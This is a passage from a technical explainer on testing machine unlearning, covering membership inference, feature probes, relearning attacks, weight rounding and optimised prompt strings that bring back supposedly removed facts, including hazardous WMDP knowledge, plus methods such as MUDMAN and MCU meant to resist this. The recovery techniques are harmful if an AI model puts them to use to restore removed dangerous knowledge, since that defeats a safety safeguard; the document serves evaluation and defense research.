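If the loss on a deleted item is well above that on comparable unseen data, the high loss reveals the deletion. Suppose gradient ascent lowers the blurred photo's probability to 0.25%, a score of about −6. Models that never saw the photo score around −1, so anyone who knows this can tell that something happened to it. A test that checks only for suspiciously low losses would count this as excellent forgetting.

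Hayes and colleagues saw this in PaLM 2, a language model they had fine-tuned on a small dataset that included 100 random strings. U-LiRA was least successful against the strings after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, it was as successful as before unlearning began. For invented personal details and false statements, its accuracy never fell below 80%.

Some examples took longer to unlearn than others, so Hayes and colleagues then dropped each string from the unlearning batches once its probability fell below its average in models that had never seen it. Many strings kept becoming less likely after they were dropped, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

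Unlearning can also expose the data of people who didn't request deletion. After ascent with descent on image classifiers, the U-LiRA attack became more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images tested, perhaps because the extra training made the network memorise them more strongly. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unlearned model's behaviour can also reveal what someone had deleted.

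### Looking inside the network

Testing outputs alone cannot show that the old features are gone. For any model, *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) constructs a second model with exactly the same outputs. The second model's hidden layer also contains all the features of the original model, connected to the output by zero weights.

Ordinary unlearning methods can also leave a lot of information behind. In one test from *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026), a network treated with SCRUB got every image of the forgotten class wrong, but a linear probe on its activations recognised about 75% of them. A tester should run the same probe on a retrained model, because good general features can separate classes that a network has never seen.

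*SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids shadow models by comparing activations within the unlearned model. It treats the activations on forgotten images as a mixture of those on retained images and those on unseen images, and estimates the unseen share, ρ. If an activation averages 10 on retained images, 4 on unseen ones and 7 on forgotten ones, these averages give an estimate of 0.5 for ρ. The test takes little compute, but because ρ can't exceed 1, an average of 1 on forgotten images would count as complete forgetting, just as 4 would, although it is far from both groups.

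*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compares activations across models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks agree on which inputs are similar. A score of 1 is a perfect match, but retrained models averaged 0.800 with one another, so that was the realistic target. SCRUB and two other methods scored substantially lower, even though they had near-zero accuracy on the forget set and membership inference succeeded less often against them.

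CKA can be misleading when retrained models differ widely from one another. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich found that separately retrained ResNet-56 networks were so dissimilar that one unlearning method matched or beat them on CKA. A single similarity score also can't show whether a model kept features it should have lost or lost features it should have kept.

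### How equal outputs can part

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich prove that two models with the same outputs but different features can disagree after a single training step on their final layers. Suppose a retrained and an unlearned network each have two activations, and both final layers have the weights (1, 1). Both networks give a fox photo and a wolf photo a score of 1. One step on the fox, with a gradient of 1 and a step size of 0.5, changes both final layers to (0.5, 1):

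| Network | Fox activations | Wolf activations | Scores before | Scores after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Unlearned | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The networks now disagree about the wolf because the unlearned one represents both animals in the same way.

In general, write φ(x) for the activations on input x and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. A step on example i changes the output on example j by −ηgᵢ times the dot product of φ(xᵢ) and φ(xⱼ). Networks with equal outputs have the same gᵢ, so any disagreement comes from the dot products. Let K be the table of dot products for all pairs of examples, and Dᵢ the list of differences between the two networks' outputs after a step on example i. Then

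Σᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K_retrained − K_unlearned‖²

The right side adds up the squared differences between the tables, which comes to 2 for the fox and the wolf. The networks still agree after a step, whichever example they train on, only if the tables are identical, so that their features on those examples are the same apart from a rotation. The disagreement is small when the gradient is small, but the loss on forgotten data is usually high, so relearning can reveal a large disagreement.

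The difference in activations doesn't affect the model's behaviour if nobody ever updates it, but it can matter once the final layer changes. The wolf's activations differ by (−1, 1) between the two networks, and the final layer's weights (1, 1) turn that difference into 0. After one step on the fox, the weights are (0.5, 1), and they turn the same difference into 0.5.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich prove that a harmless difference survives a step only if it is at right angles to the unlearned network's activations on the example used. If the activations on a set of examples together cover every direction, no such difference can survive steps on all of them. So the reply doesn't hold for published weights, or for a model whose owner will fine-tune it or delete more data from it.

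### When retraining learns something new

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich construct a case where a model retrained without a tiny share of the data learns a feature that the original model never had. Each input has three numbers. One is a shortcut that always has the same sign as the label. The product of the other two has the same sign as the label in the retained data and the opposite sign in the forgotten data.

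Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data. The product has size 0.01 in retained examples and 0.99 in forgotten ones. Their average effects are 99% × 0.01 and 1% × 0.99, which cancel exactly, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forgotten examples, nothing cancels the product's effect, so the retrained model learns the product, whose growth compounds until the shortcut is negligible by comparison. The same happens however small the forget set is.

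The construction relies on an exact cancellation that real data will rarely contain, so it proves only that this can happen. But an unlearning method that only weakens existing features would fail in this case. Random labelling, which trains the model on the forgotten examples with random labels, also fails. When the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up 49.5 times as strong as the new feature, even if the method also trains on the retain set.

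Gradient ascent does reach the retrained model's balance between the two features, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. For a long training run, its time as a fraction of retraining time approaches

∫₀^∞ exp(−z − (1 − ε)δ² sinh(2(1 − ε)z/c²)) dz

Here ε is the forgotten share, c is the size of the shortcut, and δ is the starting size of the weights that learn the product. With ε = 0.01, the fraction is about 29% when c and δ are both 1, and 99% when c is 2 and δ is 0.1. Ascent is slow because the original model already fits the forgotten examples very well, so their gradients are tiny at first. The theorem assumes a fixed learning rate and measures training time, not computation. A step on the forget set alone takes less computation than a step on all the retained data, so ascent could still use less in total.

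### Eight methods compared

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich tested eight methods on ViT-Tiny, the small image transformer, trained on CIFAR-100. They deleted 20 of the 100 classes, or 20% of the data, and made 20 models for each method. To compare features, they found the main patterns of activation that recurred across the retrained models and looked for the closest match among the unlearned ones. A score of 0 means that every pattern has a good match. They also froze each network and trained a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower:

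| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Test accuracy | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original | about 100% | about 87% | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence update | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
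| Ascent with descent | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

The other three methods scored between 78.0% and 85.5% on flowers. Ascent with descent matched retraining exactly on the forgotten classes but lost about six points on flowers, and random labelling lost about fifteen. Models missing more features generally did worse, though not always.

The flower test measures damage, so a good score doesn't show that anything was forgotten. The original model did almost as well as the retrained one. So did the influence update, a single estimated correction to the weights, even though it forgot nothing. To look for remaining information, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich trained a new final layer on the retain set plus half of the forget set. The further a model's features on the forgotten images were from the retrained model's, the more its result on this test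 generally differed too. Representation unlearning, which edits activations directly, came closest to retraining on ordinary accuracy but had one of the largest differences from it on this test. When they trained the new layer on the retain set alone, every method scored 0% on the forgotten classes, even the influence update, so the test needs some of the forgotten data.

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues also found that gradient ascent and an influence update differed significantly from retraining in recovery tests on an image classifier, but fine-tuning on the retain set did not.

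Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich then added the missing features to some of the unlearned networks, which recovered most of the lost flower accuracy. Adding random features didn't have the same effect. Copying activations from a retrained network will naturally make another network behave more like it, but the result with random features suggests that the particular features matter. Results were similar with ResNet-56 and with a forget set of 4.64%. On a dataset of house numbers, most unlearned models stayed close to the original.

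### What to measure

With one retrained model, a tester can compare accuracy, losses and new classifiers. A second retrained model gives an initial idea of how much two correct results differ. If the gap between the unlearned model and a retrained one is smaller than that, it is no evidence that unlearning failed. The stronger tests need dozens of models, so they are usually practical only on a small scale. They also test the unlearning procedure more than the individual model. Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training batches, and for ten of them U-LiRA wrongly indicated that the same deleted image had been forgotten.

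| What to measure | What to compare it with | Models needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on forget, retain and test data, and on unusual retained examples | The retrained model's accuracy | One retrained model, or about five to see the spread |
| Loss on each forgotten item, whether too low or too high | The same item's loss in retrained models | Several retrained models |
| A quick membership test with swapped groups | An average advantage of zero | Two training and unlearning runs |
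| Per-example membership inference, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Shadow models that never saw the item | 90 shadow models in the tests by Naderloui and colleagues, 128 per group for Hayes and colleagues |
| A new final layer, trained with some of the forgotten data | The same test on a retrained model | One retrained model, preferably several |
| Missing and leftover features | Features that recur across retrained models | About 20 retrained and 20 unlearned models |

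## Testing whether forgotten facts can be brought back

When a fact is removed from a large language model, there is usually no retrained model to compare with, but a tester can try to bring the fact back. If a short round of training on other material restores it, the fact must have stayed in the weights.

An older version of this test trains the unlearned model on the forgotten data itself and counts the steps until the old answers return. Deeb and Roger point out that this count has no reliable baseline. If the answers return after 50 steps, the training may have uncovered them or taught them again. Their test avoids this problem by measuring only facts that are not in the retraining data.

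### Training on some facts and testing others

The test needs a set of facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. It has four steps:

1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V.
3. Train the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers.
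4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Training on T can't teach the facts in V, because T doesn't contain them. But unlearning may have given the model a general tendency to avoid or garble answers of a certain kind. Training on T can reverse that tendency, which also brings back the facts in V. If the weights no longer contain those facts, accuracy on V should stay close to chance.

Deeb and Roger describe the test as a contest. The developer looks for the unlearning procedure U that leaves the best possible attack with the lowest score:

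min over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on V after the attack]

E is the average over random splits, and the attacker can use the unlearned weights and T. Deeb and Roger tried only one kind of attack, further training on T, so a better attacker might recover more. High accuracy on V means the weights still hold a lot of information about the answers, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that they don't.

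They built four datasets of multiple-choice questions:

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years | Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Academic questions from five broad fields | Pretraining | Questions from five other fields |
| WMDP-Deduped | Filtered questions from WMDP | Pretraining | Educational web text |
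| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with random names | Fine-tuning | MMLU questions |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text. To make the WMDP facts independent, Deeb and Roger removed questions that tested a skill or closely resembled another question, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions. For every dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Each question had four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%.

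Most experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Deeb and Roger compared three unlearning methods. The first combines gradient ascent with descent on the retain set. The second, RMU, disrupts activations on the targeted text. The third, wrong-answer training, trains the model in the ordinary way on sentences that state each incorrect option as a fact. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for T and V, because a method should remove a fact in any format. They limited each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

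They scored the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

The original model receives the same training because practice with multiple-choice questions may improve its score too. If it then scores 75% and the unlearned model scores 66%, the recovery rate is 88%. Guessing alone would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 33%, so even complete removal wouldn't bring the rate down to 0. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores shows that the unlearned model has recovered 82% of the original's advantage over guessing.

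### Facts from pretraining came back

On all three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Wrong-answer training had also lowered accuracy less in the first place. Because there were so few held-out questions, each accuracy could be off by about five points, which is far too little to change the conclusion.

The requirement to preserve other abilities doesn't explain why forgotten facts can be recovered. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and training on T still brought back most of the forgotten years. Removing the retain loss often made no difference either. They also tested an RMU model made by the WMDP team, which regained most of its lost accuracy.

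### Invented birthdays mostly stayed forgotten

The result was different for the birthdays, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for ascent with descent and for wrong-answer training. Because the original model can't score above 100%, models unlearned with the latter two methods got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after training on T, so these two methods left little knowledge that the test could detect.

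An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that the forgotten birthdays came back. In that version's dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found the mistake, replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment. They published the new result with a note about the error. A few duplicate names were enough to reverse the finding, which is a good reason not to rely on a single dataset of this kind.

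Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The randomness of the birthdays seems a less likely explanation, because the exact years of historical events are also hard to infer from one another, and the model recovered those.

Facts learned by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove, which is a problem for benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU. A method that does well on TOFU may only suppress knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretraining facts as well. This is essential for hazardous knowledge, which models usually learn in pretraining. A company that has to delete records used only in recent fine-tuning has more reason for optimism, though one dataset isn't much evidence.

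### A model known to be hiding facts

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find birthdays in a model that certainly still contained them. They froze the second half of the layers and trained the first half until the model got 98% of the birthdays right. Then they froze the first half and applied ascent with descent to the second. The first half still held everything it had learned, so changing the second half could only hide that information.

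The retain set was other random birthdays, so unlearning had to suppress the birthdays of particular people without making the model avoid all questions about birthdays. After unlearning, the model got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the retained ones. Training on T quickly raised its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

The test can therefore recover birthdays that are hidden in a model, which makes the low recovery rates in the main birthday experiment more convincing. But Deeb and Roger built this model artificially, and they don't know how well the result applies to more natural cases. They also expect the test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network.

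### Training on unrelated or similarly phrased text

Very little further training may be enough to bring knowledge back. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model unlearned with RMU that scored 29.9% on the biology questions in WMDP. After training on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples of other material could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions.

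Results on BLUR, an earlier benchmark, suggested that recovery depends on the topic of the text used for further training. Descriptions of Harry Potter characters brought back more forgotten trivia about the books than general text about magic did, and "lorem ipsum" filler brought back the least. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in that comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass over a larger dataset gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best score, most of the difference disappeared. For the Harry Potter trivia, filler text worked about as well as the character descriptions.

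They then compared topic with phrasing on TOFU. A Llama 2 model unlearned ten authors, and the test asked for the authors' full names. One set of training questions covered other facts about the same ten people, and even mentioned their names. Another asked for the full names of different authors in similar wording. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

1 − (fewest single-character edits that turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

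The questions about other authors were worded more like the test questions (average similarity 0.45) than the questions about the people in the test questions were (0.23). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about other authors brought names back within a few steps, but training on the questions about those people brought back none. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, which the model couldn't have learned from questions about someone else.

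The stock phrases that the answers share may explain this. Most of each answer consists of phrases such as "The full name of the author", and only the last few words give the name. Continued ascent raised the loss on the stock phrases more than on the names. Further training on similar questions restored the phrases, and the names returned with them.

Yoon and colleagues tested this by rewriting the forget set's questions in varied forms before unlearning. Gradient ascent then raised the loss on phrases and names about equally, and after 50 steps the names no longer came back. But the explanation may not extend to facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning loss only to the year in each sentence, and not to the stock phrases, and it made no significant difference.

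A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could reject training data about people whose records it promised to delete. But it would have little reason to reject similarly worded questions about other people, and a customer who trains the model on those could accidentally restore the deleted names. Yoon and colleagues recovered the names faster by training a small adapter than by training all the weights, so restoring them takes few resources.

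### Rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights can bring knowledge back without any training. People who run language models often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. With N bits, a simple method rounds every weight w in a block to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ)

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. With 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 0.319 and 0.338, so most of the change remains.

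Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six methods on the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with a safeguard for retained data kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After rounding to 4 bits, they had 83% of it. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. These are the scores for the Harry Potter books:

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Recall after rounding to 4 bits | Retained knowledge before rounding |
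| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent with descent | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Ascent with a KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO with descent | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

Rounding hardly changed the retrained model's recall, so it doesn't make a model recall text it never learned. Gradient ascent alone passes only because it destroyed the model. On MUSE's BBC articles, NPO without a safeguard scored 0 on both forgotten and retained material, but rounding raised its recall of the forgotten articles to 16.2 and its retained knowledge to 27.9, about half of the original model's 55.2. A model that scores 0 may therefore still hold much of what it appears to have lost.

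Zhang and colleagues blame the small step sizes that unlearning methods use to avoid damage. MUSE used a maximum of 0.00001, while ordinary training of large language models uses 0.0001 or more. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly argues that if a weight changes by less than half a rounding step, the old and new values are likely to round to the same number.

That can't be the whole explanation, because rounding doesn't usually erase small changes on average. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) points out that weights lie at many different points between the rounding steps. If every weight rises by 0.02 and the step is 0.1, about four in five weights still round to the same value. The other fifth round to the next value, which is 0.1 higher, so the average rise is still 0.02.

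The paper traces the problem to the code used for unlearning. Zhang and colleagues' code, and the OpenUnlearning toolkit when it runs on a single GPU, store weights in a 16-bit format that is too coarse for such small updates. As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights being trained never change. If storing weights more precisely lets unlearning survive rounding, a model can pass this test whether or not the facts are still in its weights.

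Several newer methods do better when the model's weights are rounded. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that unlearning survived rounding to 4 bits much better when it used adapters and merged them into the weights before rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reported no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), some facts from the BBC articles returned. The model's score on the articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 after rounding, still below the rounded retrained model's score of about 35.

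Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to take larger steps in only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With ascent and descent on the Harry Potter books, this reduced recall after rounding from 17.9 to 0. But the model's score on a general trivia test also fell, from 6.7 with the usual steps to 0.

### When the test does the teaching

A relearning test may create the knowledge it appears to uncover. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on other TOFU questions it had never seen. The researchers attribute this to accidental patterns in the data. For instance, if the correct answers tended to be longer than the wrong ones, a model could learn to choose the longest option. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could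 wrongly conclude that the model had retained the facts.

Prompts can carry information too. In one earlier test, researchers used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that made an unlearned model answer more questions correctly. With this string in front of each question, the model got nearly 55% of about 1,300 WMDP biology questions right. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry up to

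log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits

The whole string could therefore carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so listing the correct answers to 55% of the questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string could encode every answer that the model got right.

The string had enough room for the answers, but the researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it isn't obvious how the answers to the others would have got in. To test whether they had, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a string for that copy. Putting this string in front of the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

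Feng and colleagues conclude that the string put new knowledge into the model. It may instead have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, failed unlearning didn't cause the rise, because the model hadn't undergone unlearning.

Results also depend on how the model has to answer. With an optimised string, a model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it wrote the answer. After relearning, unlearned models matched the original model's accuracy at choosing letters, but fell short when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after unlearning with NPO. They recommend reporting results in several formats, along with an estimate of how much information the test itself could have added.

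Deeb and Roger's test deals with much of this criticism. T doesn't contain the facts in V, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored only 31.2% after training on T, about six points above guessing. Some of that gap may come from taking the best result over several step sizes and training lengths. But this check was possible only for the birthdays, because every version of Llama 3 was trained on text about the twentieth century. For facts from pretraining, Deeb and Roger could only choose ones that seemed independent.

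Dividing by the original model's score doesn't fully correct for a shortcut in the questions. Suppose training on T teaches a pattern that gives the right answer to half the questions in V. A model with no relevant knowledge would get that half right and guess the rest, for a score of 62.5%. An original model that answers 75% of the other half correctly would score 87.5%. The recovery rate would be 71%, even though the first model had no knowledge to recover.

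Such a strong pattern seems unlikely for the years, where the options can be as close as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. It is harder to rule out for MMLU and WMDP. A tester could check for such a pattern by repeating the training with events that happened after pretraining ended, which the model can't already know.

Deeb and Roger measured recovery only with multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show that a relearned model would write the facts out correctly. This limitation matters to a developer estimating the risk of misuse, but less to someone who has promised removal, because a model can't reliably choose the right year unless its weights hold some information about it.

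Feng and colleagues' objection hardly applies to simple rounding, which uses no data and therefore can't teach the model any answers.

### When nothing comes back

If one attempt to recover a fact fails, another might still succeed. Deeb and Roger tested one model designed to resist further training, and they restored its accuracy after trying enough combinations of step size and training length.

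Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that their method, BLADE, held up well against reworded questions, jailbreaks, membership inference and optimised strings, but did worse when they trained the model on the original forget set. That training supplies the answers again, so without a baseline it can't show how much of the information BLADE had left in the weights. The four good results don't show that BLADE removed the facts either.

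A model may also fail to recover because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for this damage by measuring how sensitive the loss is to each weight. For weight i, they average the squared gradient over a set of texts:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂wᵢ)²

A large value means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change the loss on those texts. If F is the list of these values before unlearning and F′ is the list afterwards, the change as a percentage is

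100 × ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

They calculate this separately for text about the forgotten subject, related text that the model should still handle, and ordinary Wikipedia text. For 11 methods, they unlearned WMDP from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, then gave each unlearned model a fixed amount of relearning:

| Methods | Change on the forgotten subject | Change on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained |
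| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three methods that barely altered the model | under 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU and a variant, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Ascent, ascent with descent, and an adapter method | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The model unlearned with gradient ascent regained almost nothing, while the one unlearned with RMU regained 27.4 points. The large change on Wikipedia text shows that ascent had damaged the whole model, so this difference doesn't establish that ascent removed the knowledge and RMU only suppressed it. The models unlearned with the three methods that barely altered them regained nothing because those methods hadn't made them forget anything.

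A general knowledge test would usually reveal a broken model too. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the methods that caused large changes on Wikipedia text also caused large drops in general accuracy. A tester can therefore first check MMLU and the loss on ordinary text, and treat a failure to recover the facts as evidence of forgetting only if the model still does well on both. These checks have to be repeated for each model, since RMU barely altered a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

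In these experiments, models whose sensitivity changed more on the forgotten subject tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65), so a large change doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. A small change is also hard to interpret. On TOFU, most methods changed the model's sensitivity very little. This may be enough to remove invented facts that the model learned in a short round of fine-tuning, or the methods may have done nothing. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend looking at the model's answers to decide which.

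## Choosing a stronger method when the test fails

If training on some of the forgotten facts brings back the others, running the same unlearning method for longer is unlikely to help. Deeb and Roger pushed RMU until it had ruined the model, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten event years. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that unlearning adds one shared mechanism that inhibits all the answers, so further training on a few facts removes it for the rest. A stronger method has to change the stored knowledge itself, or build a model from weights that never held it. The options that need the least compute change only the negation step, while those that need the most repeat the whole of training.

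### Leaving alone the weights that retained knowledge needs

Most methods damage retained knowledge and then repair it by training on the retain set. MUDMAN, which Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tries to avoid the damage. For each weight, it compares the gradient of the unlearning loss, gᵤ, with the gradient of the retain loss, gᵣ. The unlearning loss falls as the loss on the forget set rises. The unlearning update uses

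g = gᵤ if gᵤ and gᵣ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

For a small step, w ← w − ηg changes the retain loss by about −η times the sum of g × gᵣ over all the weights. No term in that sum can be negative, so the retain loss can't rise. Suppose a model has three weights:

| Weight | gᵤ | gᵣ | gᵤ × gᵣ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

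With η = 0.1, updating all three weights raises the retain loss by about 0.01. Skipping the second weight lowers that loss by 0.01, but the forget loss then rises by only 0.04 rather than 0.065. One batch gives a poor estimate of the retain gradient gᵣ, so MUDMAN takes its sign from a running average over many batches.

MUDMAN also trains against simulated relearning. It trains a copy of the model on the forget set, calculates the unlearning gradient on that copy, and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant circuits dormant, and gradients can't locate dormant circuits. Training the copy would reactivate them so that unlearning can continue.

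Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, using Python code and molecular biology as forget sets. They tuned each method over hundreds of runs and followed every run with a fixed amount of relearning. MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by 40%. TAR also trains against simulated relearning, but they left out its first stage, so the comparison covers only the core of TAR. The sign rule accounted for most of the improvement, and MUDMAN adds little computation or memory.

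Sondej and colleagues say Deeb and Roger's test could settle whether MUDMAN removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover, but they didn't run it. There is some reason to suspect that it only makes them harder to recover. MUDMAN changes only the first layer of each feedforward block, and this can switch hidden units off. Training can't update the weights into or out of a unit that is off, so relearning would be slow, but the outgoing weights would still hold whatever they held before.

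### The directions that relearning restores first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied which parts of a model's representations change during unlearning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the forget set, and thousands of minor ones accounted for the rest. Every unlearning method they examined mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts often reversed those changes by more than 90%, while changes to the minor components mostly survived.

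They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses in T steps:

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component, and c is a constant. If cσₖ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, 50 steps reverse 99% of the change along the dominant component and 5% of the change along the minor one. The derivation treats the network as nearly linear, which is reasonable only for small changes.

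Dominant components carry patterns that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure, so the examples in a relearning batch all change them in the same direction. Minor components carry details of individual texts, and the changes from different examples tend to cancel out. This would explain why training on one set of facts restores another, because ordinary unlearning mostly disturbs the patterns that the two sets share.

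Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the average activation and the top components before they calculate the unlearning loss, which puts most of the pressure on the minor ones. They added this step, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), to a strong baseline. The baseline pushes the outputs of feedforward layers away from their original direction, and a filter called CIR removes dominant components from the gradients. A method that starts from lower accuracy has an advantage after relearning, so they compared the two at nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten questions:

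| WMDP subject | Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer security | Baseline | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Computer security | Baseline with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Baseline | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | Baseline with MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on computer security and 64.0% on biology, compared with about 25% for guessing. With MCU, the biology answers hardly came back. But this measurement used only the held-out fifth of the questions, about 41 on security and 29 on biology, so the exact differences are uncertain. MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma and Qwen models, which makes the direction of the effect more believable. MCU took 208 steps on security instead of 96.

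MCU helps much less without the gradient filter. Added to plain RMU, it lowered the score on security questions after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. In the main comparison, which didn't match the starting accuracies, the filter alone cut the baseline's score from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding MCU cut it to 31.6%. Combining the filter with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes make little difference, cut the security score further, to 28.5%, but MCU did better on biology. Someone with a failed test should probably start with the filter, then try it with MCU and with sharpness-aware minimisation.

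### Making relearning slow on purpose

Some methods aim directly at slow relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* measures it by training the unlearned model on the forget set and adding up how far the loss is above its minimum, L*, at each step:

delay = (L₀ − L*) + (L₁ − L*) + … + (L_K − L*)

Lₜ is the loss after t steps. This sum, the delay, grows when the loss falls slowly, but also when the loss starts high. If the loss starts 2 above its minimum and that gap halves at every step, the delay approaches 4. If the gap starts at 8 and halves at the same rate, the delay approaches 16. Extra gradient ascent could therefore increase the delay without making the model relearn more slowly.

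The accompanying method blends a little random initialisation into the weights at every step:

w ← αw + (1 − α) × (random weights) − η∇R(w) + cη∇F(w)

The paper tests this on a ResNet50 image classifier from which it deletes a random 30% of the training data. A retrained model classified 47.0% of the forgotten images correctly. The original model got 50.8% right after random blending without ascent, 51.8% after blending with ascent, and 60.9% after fine-tuning on the retain set. Blending therefore accounted for most of the improvement over fine-tuning, and the ascent term did not help here.

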